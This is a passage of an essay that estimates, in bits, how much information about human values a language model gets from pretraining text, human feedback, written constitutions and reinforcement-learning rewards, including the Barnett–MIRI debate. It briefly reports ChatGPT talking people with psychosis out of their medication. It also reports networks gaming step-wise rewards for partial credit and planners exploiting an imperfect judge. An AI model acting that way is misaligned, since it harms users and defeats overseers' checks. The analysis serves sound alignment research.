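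On average, the models stored 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter was a 16-bit number and 3.8 when it was a 32-bit number, so doubling the precision added less than 10%. At the researchers' overall figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 as Ord describes it could store 0.36 bits per training token instead of 3.

The units are confusing here too. Morris and colleagues give one small model's capacity as 23.9 MB in a caption but as 25.1 million bits, or about 3 MB, in their table. They also say that 15 trillion tokens take up about 7 terabytes. That would be under 4 bits per token, which is about right for well-compressed text, but plain text would take up about 60 terabytes.

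Other methods give lower capacities. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorize random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter.

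DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 0.8 to 4 bits each, it could store between 1.3 and 6.4 trillion bits, or 1% to 6% of the information its training text supplies. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of random-string results has about 7 million parameters, over 200,000 times fewer.

Limited capacity affects a model's general knowledge less than its memory for details. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they reach capacity and then begin to replace memorized details with general patterns. "People hate being humiliated in public" takes far fewer bits to store than a thousand stories of public humiliation. Individual facts are harder to compress than general patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would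 take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li's result also makes repetition harder to account for. In theory, a repeated sentence supplies no new information, but real models retain more of what they see often. Writers have condemned theft millions of times, so a model will almost certainly learn that people disapprove of it. If only a dozen writers ever expressed some other judgment, a model may not learn it, even though the text contains it.

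### The share that values would need

The estimates of N from earlier steps can be compared with both the text and the model's storage.

| Estimate of N | Share of the text's 10^14 bits | Share of V4-Pro's storage, at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 bits (what a good parent knows) | 1 part in 1,000,000 | 1 part in 58,000 |
| 8 × 10^8 bits (Dearnaley's lowest figure) | 1 part in 125,000 | 1 part in 7,200 |
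| 2 × 10^10 bits (a genome and a childhood) | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 290 |
| 8 × 10^12 bits (Dearnaley's highest figure) | 8% | 140% |

Supplying the amounts of information in Dearnaley's range would therefore take between about 0.001% and 8% of the text. His highest figure wouldn't fit in the model, but it covers an illustrated library of expert knowledge, most of which isn't about values.

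Most of the bits in pretraining text determine things like which synonym a writer chose, which year a bridge opened, or what a programmer called a variable, none of which separates good goals from bad ones. The usual mistake is to count every bit as information about values, which gives a total 5,000 times that of the genome and a childhood together.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* reports that about 25% of Llama 3's training data was mathematics and reasoning and 17% was code, which leaves 58% for other text. In the study of everyday conversations, 4.7% of the samples had moral content. If the same were true of this other text, passages with moral content would contain about 2.7 × 10^12 of the 10^14 bits. By a rough calculation, these passages would need one new bit about values in every 45 tokens, or about every two sentences, to supply 20 billion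 bits about values. To supply 100 million bits, they would need one in every 9,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article.

Moral writing is very repetitive, so it may supply less than one new bit every two sentences, although passages with no moral content would add some information. By this calculation, 100 million bits looks easy to reach, but it is unclear whether 20 billion is.

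### Testing the model instead

Testing a pretrained model's moral judgments avoids the need to count the information. If the model makes the judgments that N is supposed to specify, within the tolerated error, pretraining supplied enough information, whatever N is.

If the questions are a random sample of ordinary moral judgments, the score on such a test also estimates the error rate on the judgments the test left out. A model that answers all 300 questions correctly on such a test probably has an error rate below 1%, the tolerance chosen for N. Showing that catastrophic errors occur less than once in a million cases would take about 3 million questions answered without a catastrophic error.

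Real tests are seldom random samples. Researchers tend to write questions with clear answers, and the answers to published tests may appear in the training text. Most publicly available models have also been trained on human feedback, so a good score reflects both stages of training. To measure what pretraining alone contributes, researchers have to test the model before it is trained on feedback.

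Small models can give an upper bound on N. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* includes models with only 500 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can store about 1.8 billion bits, less than a third of the capacity of the human genome. If it made ordinary moral judgments as well as a person, N could be no larger than that capacity, which would also have to hold grammar, geography and everything else the model knew. One participant in the debate about GPT-4 said it would be surprising if models much smaller than the genome turned out to represent human values accurately.

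### Whose values the text contains

Researchers can also test whether a model predicts how people answer surveys. Its accuracy depends heavily on whose answers they use, because the training text doesn't represent everyone equally. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual. DeepSeek put more emphasis on multilingual data for V4, according to The Decoder. Language is only a rough guide to culture, since many people write in English about societies where few people speak it.

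Suppose 92% of the text about some moral question comes from country A, where 80% of people answer yes, and 8% comes from country B, where 20% do. A model that can't identify which country a question comes from will learn to give yes a probability of about 75%. The KL divergence of this prediction from people's actual answers is only 0.01 bits per answer in country A but 0.97 bits in country B. Giving both answers equal probability would reduce the divergence in country B to 0.28 bits. The problem disappears if the question names the country and the model has learned enough about both. A model may therefore have learned a minority's values and still describe the majority's when nobody specifies whose values they mean.

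Even if a model predicts every survey answer correctly, this shows only that it has learned people's stated preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) examines the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values, an assumption philosophers increasingly doubt. Li also quotes a warning by Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of models' cultural alignment.

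### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

The best-known argument that pretraining has supplied enough information relies on what people observed when they talked to GPT-4. In his 2023 essay on value misspecification, Barnett argued that the model had nearly solved a problem that writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had described as hard.

Barnett had in mind the problem of building a function that anyone can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI may understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett wasn't claiming that MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about people. He quoted a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the story of Mickey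 Mouse ordering a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called the story a fairly realistic picture of AI.

GPT-4 didn't seem to make this kind of mistake. It usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that developers could ask it whether an outcome was good and use the answers as a value function. He thought its judgment was close to an average person's and expected later models to match ordinary people. He published no test scores. His evidence was the common experience of using the model, whose behavior also reflected whatever it had learned from human feedback.

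Another participant restated the argument in terms of bits, and Barnett accepted the summary. In this restatement, an AI is unlikely to acquire human values by chance if they are complex. But a short piece of code can now call GPT-4 and ask it what is good, so a very short message is enough to point to roughly human values.

A defender of MIRI's position answered that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up what was good. That program would also be short, but nobody would expect it to align an AI. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. The phone example does show that the usefulness of a short pointer depends on what it points to.

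### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, a point he repeated in his later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's goals, and good predictions don't put it there. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, useful parts that wouldn't solve the main problem. In this reply he accepts that pretraining supplies the information but disputes whether it reaches the system's goals.

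Barnett objected that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Another critic pointed out that the surprise was how well much weaker systems understood people, since no one disputed what a superintelligence would understand. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't expected GPT-4, but didn't think it changed the theory.

Other defenders of MIRI argued that passable judgment isn't enough once a powerful system searches for plans that score well. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, of which only 100 are acceptable, and a judge that is right 99% of the time checks each one. The judge approves 99 acceptable plans and about 10,000 unacceptable ones, so about 99% of the approved plans are bad. If 900,000 of the plans had been acceptable, only about 0.1% of the approved plans would be bad. The accuracy needed therefore depends on how far the planner searches beyond the plans that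 people would normally consider.

Soares similarly thought that a model could answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person without identifying what is worth pursuing with great power, because small flaws in its account of how people reason could lead to very different futures. But he thought most of the difficulty of alignment was in getting an AI to pursue any chosen target at all. His best guess was that developers should point an AI at human judgment instead of describing good outcomes directly.

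Barnett asked whether a moral and intelligent person who acquired godlike power would destroy the world. One commenter answered "probably yes", since a good neighbor isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and people have thought very little about how to be a good all-powerful ruler. Another defender of MIRI denied that the argument depended on superhuman morality. In his view, it takes fewer bits to make an AI accept correction than to make it behave like a trustworthy human, and far fewer than to make it carry out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He thought even the smallest of these numbers was very large but gave no figures.

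Another commenter observed that part of the dispute came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI's writers often meant what people would conclude after far more thought than anyone has given the subject. GPT-4 could give the first kind of answer, as could almost any adult. The commenter thought the second kind would take new moral ideas and be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries.

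Barnett replied that an AI with a limited task, such as curing cancer without harming patients, needs only ordinary judgment. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's encyclopedia had called even this problem "insanely difficult", so GPT-4's progress on it should still count. When Barnett asked for a concrete prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would propose pointing them at human judgment, but admitted that the experiment was only a loose test of the ability he cared about, since an AI could think of the idea without judging values well itself.

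The estimate of N covers ordinary judgments that most people share today, which is close to Barnett's meaning. His evidence therefore supports the view that pretraining supplies most of the information N measures, at roughly the error rate of an ordinary person. It doesn't show that none of the remaining errors would be catastrophic, which is a rarer and more important property.

### Since the GPT-4 exchange

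Several prominent researchers have moved closer to Barnett's view of what pretraining teaches models about human values. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says pretrained models understand human values "fairly innately now". He left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. The article also says Anthropic relies on this understanding when it trains its Claude models on a written constitution, because a model has to know what "harmless" means before a rule about it can help.

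The article also gives reasons to doubt that such understanding is enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of the research organization Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people. Neither disputes that current models have learned a great deal about human values.

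Yudkowsky and Soares take this for granted on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet has talked some of them out of it. They call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Their argument no longer depends on pretraining text containing too little information about values, because it concerns how much of that information ends up in what an AI wants.

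## Counting the information in human feedback

One can estimate the information in human feedback by finding the maximum information in a single piece, correcting for noise and repetition, and multiplying by the number of pieces.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan supply a common framework, which they developed for robots. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), they treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thinks of it that way. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. The framework needs the set of options and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that the person chooses option c is

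P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is how much the person values the behavior that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks options they value more. The robot uses this formula to update the probability of each reward function the person might have.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that someone values A one point above B or B one point above A. If β is 1, the person picks their favorite 73% of the time, so their choice supplies 0.16 bits on average. If β is 3, they pick it 95% of the time, and their choice supplies 0.72 bits.

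A person's choice among m options supplies at most log₂ m bits, however good their judgment is. For demonstrations and rules, the options are far from equally likely, so the limit is the total surprise of the text, which is the sum of log₂(1/p) over its tokens, where p is each token's probability.

| Feedback | Options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Ranking of 4 answers | 4! = 24 | 4.6 bits |
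| Ranking of 9 answers | 9! = 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| Demonstration of 200 tokens | Every possible answer | About 600 bits, at 3 bits per token |
| Written rule of 100 characters | Every possible rule | About 100 bits, at 1 bit per character |

Developers often split a ranking into pairs for training, which makes it easy to overcount the information in it. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 pairs but carries only 18.5 bits, because if A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A beats C.

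Jeon and colleagues illustrate learning from a comparison with a robot that has to cross a room that has a rug in it. The robot is uncertain about three weights: how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching the goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, the robot can discard the half of the possible weights that favor walking on the rug. But both paths end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about how much the goal matters.

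A demonstration eliminates more possibilities, but most of the information in it concerns wording. Suppose a user asks for help forging a signature, and a demonstrator writes a 200-token refusal that carries roughly 600 bits. If the model had given refusals a probability of one in eight, the decision to refuse supplies 3 of those bits. The rest mostly record which of many possible refusals the demonstrator wrote, and someone with the same values could have written a different one. The learner may also mistake a shortcut taken under time pressure for a preference if it assumes that the demonstrator considered every possible answer.

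The information in a critique or rule also depends on what else the person could have said. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and a learner that takes this into account gets more information from the same words.

One way to measure the information a rule supplies is to compare how well the model predicts people's judgments with and without it. The gain is log₂(p₂/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to all of the judgments together before and after reading the rule. Scoring the judgments together avoids counting the same information repeatedly. If 1,000 questions all depend on whether people prefer cats to dogs, the rule "people prefer cats" saves 1 bit, because the model could have predicted the other 999 answers from the first. The gain measured this way can't exceed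 the surprise of the rule.

Richer formats don't always help. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that yes-or-no labels discard how strongly people prefer an answer. But *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can make a simple counting method recover the correct ranking more reliably. Discarding the grades can't add information, so the counting method must handle noisy grades badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings imply significantly different preferences, whether the annotators are people or AI systems.

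### Correcting for noise

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons by paid labelers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), these labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The number of bits in the comparisons depends on how one explains the disagreements, because an agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy.

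| Explanation of 72.6% agreement | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|
| One labeler is always right and the other errs 27.4% of the time | 0.15 |
| Both try to report the same truth, and each errs independently 16.4% of the time | 0.36 |
| Both are right on 45% of the pairs and guess on the rest | 0.45 |

The middle figure, p = 0.836, is the solution to p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, since two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The first explanation is the most common mistake, because it attributes errors that both labelers make to only one of them.

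*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the majority should have agreed with them 81% of the time. If everyone were guessing on the hard pairs, the majority's agreement should have stayed at 72%. If researchers and labelers erred independently and equally often, it should have reached 78%. This last prediction is close to the result, so 0.36 bits is a reasonable figure for this kind of work.

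It may be too high for other tasks. *HREF* (2024) recruited 16 annotators who had university degrees and had passed a screening test, but their agreement still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the type of task.

The calculation also can't detect mistakes that everyone makes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* lists two known biases, toward longer answers and toward whichever answer comes first. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) measured several biases in existing datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, the rule "pick the overly lengthy response" matched 57% of the choices it applied to, which provides only about 0.015 bits per choice. In another dataset, a rule favoring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to, but it applied to only 12% of the pairs. These biases explain a small part of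 the information in a label. But unlike random errors, a shared bias doesn't average out over many labels, so a model trained on a million comparisons can learn it precisely.

Developers can try to remove bad labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in a widely used Anthropic dataset is inconsistent. It introduces a training method that estimates which labels are reversed, and removing those labels improved the resulting models. In the earlier summarization project, leaving out labelers with poor agreement rates didn't help. Both results make sense in terms of information. A labeler who is right 70% of the time still supplies 0.12 bits per answer, so dropping them loses information, while a label that is probably reversed does harm in training that weights all labels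 equally.

### Correcting for repetition

Multiplying 0.36 bits by the number of labels gives the total information only if each label answers a new question, which is rarely true. Findeis and colleagues show this by compressing comparisons into a few written principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice. Their program then merges similar principles, tests whether each one helps a model reproduce the original choices, and keeps the best.

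One test used a dataset of 30 choices generated from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Once the learner knows the three topics, the labels supply three bits rather than 30, because one label settles each preference and the other 27 repeat the answers.

Another test used human choices that a model could already predict fairly well. GPT-4o predicted new choices about as well without principles as with principles drawn from 65 comparisons, so for typical preferences the principles added almost nothing. The researchers then reversed every label. GPT-4o alone matched 27% of the reversed choices, and with principles drawn from the reversed labels it matched 66%. Telling it to pick the opposite of its usual choice would have matched 73%. For a model that already knew what people usually prefer, that one-bit instruction would have helped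 more than the principles extracted from 65 labels.

Labels added more information where people's preferences differed from the model's default. Findeis and colleagues wrote three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, based on 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each set improved predictions for its own user but didn't transfer well to the other. They also found that one regional group seemed to favor concise answers, while another often wanted more detailed descriptions.

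Written principles lose some of the detail in the choices, and several different sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well. Principles can also leave out the direction of a preference. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) extracts categories such as "conciseness" from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, and notes that the category alone doesn't specify whether the person wants more or less of it, which takes another bit to record.

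Each additional comparison adds less information, because it partly repeats what earlier ones showed. If the results of n comparisons depend on d quantities, such as how much people care about each of d features of a response, a standard statistical approximation is that the comparisons supply roughly (d/2) × log₂ n bits about those quantities. For 100 features, a million comparisons supply about 1,000 bits, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 50. Real judgments surely depend on more than 100 features, since a question about medicine and one about divorce raise different issues. The information in a million comparisons is therefore between about 1,000 bits and the 360,000 left after the correction for noise.

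### Choosing better questions

Developers can reduce repetition by asking people only for information the model hasn't already learned. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback with the highest *expected information gain*, the mutual information between the person's reward function and their answer. In their experiments with simple simulated robots, demonstrations were best when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Developers of language models commonly use the same order.

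A rater's answer can be hard to predict and still supply no information about which reward model is right. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a reward model, and they all predict that raters will choose answer A half the time. Asking a rater can't help distinguish between the versions, because they all make the same prediction. If half the versions predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but a rater's answer now supplies 0.53 bits about which half is right.

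Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put this idea into practice at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, their model writes 16 responses, and a reward model with 100 variants predicts how a rater would compare each pair. The system then asks about the pair for which the variants' predictions differ most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Asking raters to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal nothing useful, so the system picks "positive" and "Neutral."

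With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. Twenty thousand choices carry at most 20,000 bits, so at least 90% of the conventional method's nominal 200,000 bits weren't needed for that level of performance. Some of the gain came from updating the model continuously as the answers arrived. The researchers also predict that a million choices could match a billion, but they got this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their data. A reward model made the choices in place of human raters, so the gains with real people may differ.

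Asking about everything uncertain can still waste questions. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) direct questions toward the uncertainty that matters most for improving the model's behavior. This is the same idea as excluding from N the details that no acceptable goal depends on.

### Written rules and AI-generated labels

Developers can also write down what they want. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 is more than 20,000 words long. At six characters per word and one bit per character, 20,000 words hold about 120,000 bits, a third of what a million noisy comparisons could carry. A written rule can cover cases that no labeler sees.

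But 120,000 bits is an upper limit on the information the constitution supplies about values. Some of its text is explanation or repetition, and a pretrained model could have predicted much of the rest, such as that honesty is good. The better measure is how much more accurately the model predicts its developers' judgments after reading it. On ordinary moral questions the gain may be close to zero, as it was for the principles drawn from typical preferences. It should be larger where the developers had to choose between reasonable options, such as when an operator's instructions conflict with a user's interests.

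In a method called constitutional AI, a model uses written rules to judge answers, and developers train on its judgments instead of human ones. The model can produce millions of labels cheaply, but they can't contain more information about people than the model and the rules already held. This is because the labels are computed from those two things, possibly with some randomness, and processing information can't create more of it. If a model labels ten million comparisons using only the rule "do what's best for humanity", its developers have supplied about 27 bits, one for each character.

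AI labels can still be very useful. They can make a model act on information that previously affected only its predictions. They can also spell out what a rule implies in thousands of specific situations, so the trained model doesn't have to work it out each time. And if a large model labels answers for a small one, the small model may learn things about people that it didn't know. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied choices to a much smaller model, which could learn no more about people than the larger one had learned from its own training.

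### Adding up the totals

Developers of leading models rarely publish how many human labels they use, though Meta reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Asghari and colleagues give a complete count for their 2026 experiment, which used one choice for each of 200,000 training prompts. If people had made those choices, the choices would have supplied at most about 72,000 bits after the correction for noise.

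A generous estimate for a large developer might include a million comparisons, 100,000 human-written demonstrations of 200 tokens each, and a 20,000-word constitution. The comparisons and the constitution together carry at most about 480,000 bits. The demonstrations have a total surprise of about 60 million bits, but most of that is wording. Moral passages in pretraining text would need to supply one new bit about values in every 45 tokens to provide 20 billion bits. If the demonstrations supply bits at the same rate, they add about 440,000, which brings the total to just under a million bits.

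| Source | Nominal bits | Bits about values, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 demonstrations | 60,000,000 | 440,000 |
| 20,000-word constitution | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | About 61,000,000 | About 920,000 |

Repetition would lower the total, probably by a lot. If most comparisons reflect a few hundred general preferences, and the demonstrations and constitution mostly illustrate the same ones, the total could be a few thousand bits. A reasonable range for human feedback is therefore 10^3 to 10^6 bits.

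### The claim that feedback is too narrow

Critics of RLHF often say that people can't supply information fast enough to align a powerful system, as the online post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* does informally when it says people can't give good enough feedback fast enough. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) make the narrower point in *Feedback Descent* that each comparison conveys at most one bit and discards the reasons for the choice. *The Alignment Bottleneck* derives a formal limit. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, lists a minimum rate of human feedback among the applications of a theorem, but calls such applications qualitative unless they follow directly from it.

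The totals support the claim if feedback has to supply all the information. Even a million bits is only 1% of the lowest estimate of N, 10^8 bits, and 0.005% of the 20 billion bits for a machine that knows nothing about people. But a machine that has finished pretraining already knows something about people, so whether a million bits is enough depends on how much information it still lacks.

Small amounts of feedback can also be enough for some goals. The online post *compendium of problems with rlhf* describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of human feedback. Its developers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. A backflip is far simpler than human values, so this shows only that a goal that is hard to write down can still take few bits to convey.

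How quickly people supply information depends partly on the format of their feedback. If a comparison takes a minute, a rater supplies 0.36 bits per minute, while a fast typist produces about 600. At the $16 an hour that *HREF* paid its annotators, 10^8 bits from comparisons would cost about $74 million and take 4.6 million hours. A large company could afford that, although the calculation assumes that no label repeats information from another. By the same calculation, 20 billion bits would cost about $15 billion.

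Written critiques could make much better use of people's time. Lee and colleagues pair each comparison with a comment, such as that a drawn unicorn's legs should connect to its body, and a language model uses the comments to revise the work. Their method matched or beat several specialized ones at designing molecules and improving prompts. The results show that models can use critiques, but they don't measure how much information people would convey in them, because AI models and software supplied most of the comments.

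The other half of the complaint, that feedback isn't good enough, may matter more as systems improve. If answers became so hard to judge that two raters agreed only 55% of the time, a comparison would carry about 0.07 bits, a fifth of the current figure. Asghari and colleagues expect comparing responses to become too difficult for people, and suggest that a person could instead check an AI's explanation of why one response is better. The explanation could help people report what they value with fewer mistakes, provided that it didn't persuade them to approve of something they would otherwise reject, though it wouldn't add information about their values.

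## Counting the information in reinforcement learning rewards

Outcome rewards are much cheaper than human feedback because nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can give a model millions of scores. How much information these scores supply about values depends on the bits per score, the number of scores that aren't redundant, and the share of the bits that concerns values and not just tasks.

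### The limit per attempt

Let A be the model's attempt, r its score, and G the rule the grader uses to score attempts. The attempt and the score together supply this much information about the rule:

I(A, r; G) = I(A; G) + I(r; G | A)

The term I(A; G) is zero if the model knows nothing about the grader beyond its earlier scores, because then a new attempt can't contain anything new about the rule. The term I(r; G | A) can't exceed the entropy of the score. If the model passes with probability p, that entropy is

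H = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

A model that almost always fails learns a lot from a pass, but passes are too rare to raise the average much. A model that passes 99% of the time averages 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as one that passes 1% of the time. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord points out that this could make it hard to train models to be more than 99% reliable, as many practical uses require.

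When a model rarely succeeds, a demonstration supplies much more information than a pass-or-fail score. If the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, showing it that answer supplies about 10 bits, as much as pass-or-fail scores on almost 900 attempts.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, describes a small test of this difference. A simple network had to learn a target value among 10, 100 or 500 options. When training showed it the target, it needed 2 attempts however many options there were. When training gave it only a pass-or-fail score, it needed 19, 129 and 599 attempts. If every score supplied a full bit, 7 attempts would have been enough for 100 options, but a random guess among 100 passes only 1% of the time, so its score supplies much less than a bit. A learner that never repeated a wrong guess would need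 about 50 attempts on average, so the network's 129 wasn't very far from the best possible result.

Counting one bit per attempt therefore usually overestimates the information, and so does applying the formula to the average pass rate over many problems. Suppose a model passes 99% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half. The formula gives 1 bit per attempt for the average pass rate of 50%, but each attempt supplies only 0.08 bits.

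### Groups of attempts and scores for each step

Developers often sample several attempts at each problem and compare each score with the group's average. This reduces noise, but the group's scores can supply fewer bits than there are attempts. If a problem has one correct answer, attempts with the same answer get the same score. When eight attempts give three different answers, there are only four possible outcomes, since either one of the three answers is right or none is. The scores then supply at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, not 8. In general, the scores for M different answers supply at most log₂(M + 1) bits.

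Repeating a problem also can't supply more information than its answer contains, which is at most 10 bits if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Neither limit applies to tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a program, where a group can supply up to 1 bit per attempt.

A reward with more possible values can carry more information. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model to write database queries. A query earned 1 if it returned the right result, 0 if it returned a wrong one, and −1 if it broke the format rules. A score with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he isn't sure a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

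Developers can also score each step of an attempt. Twenty pass-or-fail scores carry up to 20 bits, and they can show the model where it went wrong. A single score for the whole attempt can't show this because, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out, attempts with completely different errors may receive the same number.

But step-by-step scores give a model more ways to earn reward without doing the task. When the blog's author rewarded the simple network for getting closer to the target, the network took 7,004 attempts to succeed with 10 options and still hadn't succeeded after 10,000 attempts with 100 options. The author thinks it learned to collect partial credit for near misses. Badly chosen training settings could also explain the failure. The author blames such settings for the poor results of a follow-up test on language models, in which only 3 of 120 runs succeeded.

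### The inefficiency argument

Ord compares these bits with the computation needed to get them. According to his essay, DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Each attempt receives one score, so the model gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, compared with about 3 bits per token in pretraining. An AI agent working on a task that takes a person hours might write a million tokens before it receives a score. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

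He adds that these figures are upper bounds, and that a bit about success may be more useful than many of the bits in web text. He expects the shortage of information to reduce breadth more than depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

Ord links the argument to test results in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. In OpenAI's published charts for a mathematics benchmark, using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the o1 model's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more computation on its answers raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computation to produce that larger gain.

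The shortage of information probably explains only part of this. If each bit simply took 10,000 times as much computation as in pretraining, the computation per bit would stay the same as training continued. On the charts, though, each further gain of the same size takes many times more computation than the last. Attempts tend to get longer during training, which increases the computation per bit, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

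### Tests with very small updates

If rewards supply few bits, a model shouldn't need to change many of its weights to absorb them. John Schulman tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. For each large weight matrix W, the adapter has two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The width of the thin matrices is the adapter's rank, which is at least 1.

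In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. If each problem had one correct answer, the limit for groups of attempts lowers the maximum to about 50,000 bits. By contrast, in supervised training, where the model learns to predict example answers token by token, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

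*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports results with much smaller adapters. The smallest was a single number. Fixed matrices expanded it into changes throughout a model with over 7 billion parameters, and training it improved performance by 4%. An adapter of 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits at 16 bits each, did much better. The model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning with this adapter, compared with 83% after supervised training with an adapter of the same size.

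The size of that gain is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. Results on a wider set of six mathematics tests are more informative. The average score rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trained numbers and to 55% with full fine-tuning, although the 40% and 55% figures came from another study. So 208 bits were enough for about two-thirds of the improvement, and the model with 13 trained numbers can't have retained more than about 208 bits about the grader, however many scores it received.

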